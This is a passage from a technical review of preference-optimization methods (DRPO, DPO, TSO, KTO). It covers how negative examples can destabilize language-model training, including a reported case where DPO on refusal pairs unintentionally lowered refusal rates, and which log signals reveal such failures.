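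Their own method trains a second model to find bad completions that the policy is still fairly likely to produce. With these fresh negatives, the probability of offensive completions kept falling to a much lower level, at nearly the same average reward. Continuing to push down negatives can therefore be safe, at least in this small test, when the policy is still fairly likely to produce them.

### Weighting negatives by their distance from the policy

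Huo and colleagues taper negatives according to how unlikely they are under the current policy alone. Their method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), measures the remoteness of a response as D = −log π_θ(y|x), averaged over tokens for text, and multiplies the negative's weight by

ω = exp(−λ · max(0, D − τ)/c)

A negative example keeps its full weight below the threshold τ. Beyond τ, the weight decays at a rate set by λ and c. The gradient does not flow through ω.

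TOPR, DPO and KTO measure how far a response's probability has moved from an earlier value. If a rejected response was extremely unlikely from the start, its log-ratio is still near zero, so these losses push its probability down at or near full strength. The squeezing effect is worst for these responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives" and finds that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress their gradients. DRPO reduces their weight immediately.

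To see what the taper does over time, suppose a policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and every training step only pushes the same one down, with a learning rate of 0.01. In the tapered run, τ is 0 and λ/c is 1, so ω equals that response's probability.

| Updates | Probability with a fixed weight | Probability with the taper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 6 in a billion | 6.4% |
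| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.5% |

Huo and colleagues prove that, without a taper, the probability of a repeatedly penalized choice falls exponentially with the number of updates, and that a taper slows this decline to a power law.

One experiment tested whether remote negatives cause instability, using an artificial task with continuous actions in which all the negatives had the same reward but lay at different distances from the policy. Removing negatives within five standard deviations of the policy's mean hardly affected the collapse, but removing or capping those farther away prevented it. Shrinking all negatives by the same factor also prevented it, which suggests that the total size of the downward push was part of the problem.

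This cause was measured for that task, but it applies only partly to language models. The gradient grows with distance when actions are continuous but levels off when the model chooses among tokens, so the danger for language models comes from training against negative examples for too long.

In the Countdown test, the training data had one correct expression and 9 to 16 wrong ones for each puzzle. The table compares DRPO with three other methods.

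| Method | Correct on a single deterministic attempt | At least one correct in eight attempts | Valid expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymRE | 6.80% | 14.38% | 99.48% |
| TOPR variant | 7.53% | 14.41% | 99.14% |
| DPO | 2.32% | 8.48% | 66.24% |
| DRPO | 7.62% | 15.72% | 99.40% |

DRPO's lead of 1.3 points with eight attempts is only about seven of the 500 validation puzzles, but DPO's failure is much too large to be noise. DPO started from a fine-tuned model that already scored between 10% and 14% with eight attempts, and its score fell at every β tested. By the end of training, a third of its expressions broke the rules of arithmetic or of the puzzle.

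The best settings give only limited support for using negatives at all. AsymRE did best with a baseline that gave the negatives no weight. DRPO did best with τ at 0, so no negative kept its full weight, even though the method is partly meant to preserve nearby negatives. With the chosen λ and c, a wrong expression got a weight of 0.52 if its tokens had a typical probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if they had a typical probability of 0.05.

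### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO pairs every negative with a positive, but its loss can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

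They reproduced it in the simplest case, with one prompt and one-token answers. After briefly fine-tuning each model on the preferred answers, they trained it with DPO on a single pair. The table gives averages over ten prompts, including the preferred token's lowest probability during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
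| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training used only one example, so neither batch composition nor a conflict between prompts can be the cause. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how the model represents tokens. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector h, which summarizes the text so far, and the token's vector W. For one-token answers, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

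Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", and the first coordinate roughly tracks agreement. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting its vector from that of "No" gives (1, 1), which points toward agreement. If h moves by that amount, the logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 3, and the logit of "Yes" rises by 3. From starting probabilities of 90% for "No" and 5% for each of the others, "No" drops to 25% and "Yes" rises to 75%. The DPO loss still improves because "No" is now 133 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times.

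For longer responses, the risk also depends on the hidden vectors along the way. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of those vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, Razin and colleagues score each pair by

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. If H⁺ is (3, 1), the score is 4 when H⁻ is (4, 2) and −7 when H⁻ is (1, 0). Longer rejected responses tend to score higher because the inner products between hidden vectors are almost always positive, and a longer response adds more of these products.

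The score was tested by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same paper shows how this can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to prefer refusals. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

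Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO uses each response as the other's baseline, so it had to treat one refusal as the negative and push its probability down. A loss with an absolute label for each response could have treated both refusals as positive.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Less training alone would not explain an increase, so this is good evidence that pairs with similar responses caused the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO has the same problem.

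Another remedy is to stop pushing once a response has moved far enough. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, found that negatives always dominated under the original DPO loss and replaced it with

L = max(0, γ_w − βr(x,y_w)) + max(0, γ_l + βr(x,y_l))

With β at 0.1 and both margins γ at 1, the loss stops pushing a rejected response down once its log-ratio reaches −10 nats, and it separately pushes the preferred response up until its log-ratio reaches 10 nats. The full method scored 30.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.4% for DPO. However, the full method also used answers from people and from a larger model, so the gain may not come from the loss.

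### Warning signs in training logs

A falling loss does not rule out any of these failures. In plain REINFORCE, the loss can fall without limit while the outputs turn to nonsense. In DPO, it falls throughout likelihood displacement. The gap between preferred and rejected rewards, which developers often monitor, can also look healthy while preferred responses become less likely. For example, average rewards of −2 and −4.5 give a gap of 2.5, but at β = 0.1 the preferred responses have become 20 nats less likely on average.

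The log-ratios of each class are more informative. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when KTO's learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable examples both decline, whereas ideally only the undesirable ones should. Flat desirable rewards are not a concern if the reference model has already been fine-tuned, because it is then hard to improve on. This joint decline is easy to cause when switching methods, since KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

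KTO's logged KL estimate can hide such a decline because the clamp turns a negative average into 0. Recovery can also be slow, especially when the reference point z0 is high, because KTO gives little weight to positive examples far below it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when they skipped supervised fine-tuning, models trained with DPO gave much longer responses, rambling and inventing entire conversations. KTO kept response length roughly the same, also without supervised fine-tuning. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a pretrained model has not learned where an answer should stop, and DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, including their endings.

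| Failure | Logged sign | Relevant batch or baseline choice | Status of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of plain REINFORCE | More invalid outputs | A higher baseline gives negatives more weight | Measured: tapering only the negatives prevented it |
| Damage from uncapped importance weights | Rising gradient norm, recorded before clipping | A small batch lets one large weight dominate | Plausible: label mix and clipping changed together |
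| Likelihood displacement in DPO | Preferred log-ratios fall while the gap grows | The rejected response is the baseline, so the choice of pairs matters | Measured: removing similar pairs reversed the drop in refusals |
| KTO with too high a learning rate | Log-ratios of both classes fall | The clamp hides the fall; a high z0 slows recovery | Learning rate observed in tuning; mechanism untested |
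| Rambling after DPO | Longer responses | The pair's baseline cancels a fall shared by both responses | Lack of fine-tuning measured; role of the baseline plausible |

Log-ratios are computed only on the recorded responses, so they can show that those responses lost probability but not which other responses gained it. In OLMo, the preferred token lost most of its probability both when another spelling of "yes" gained it and when the opposite answer did. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling new responses from the policy during training, on a fixed set of prompts, and checking their length, format and meaning.
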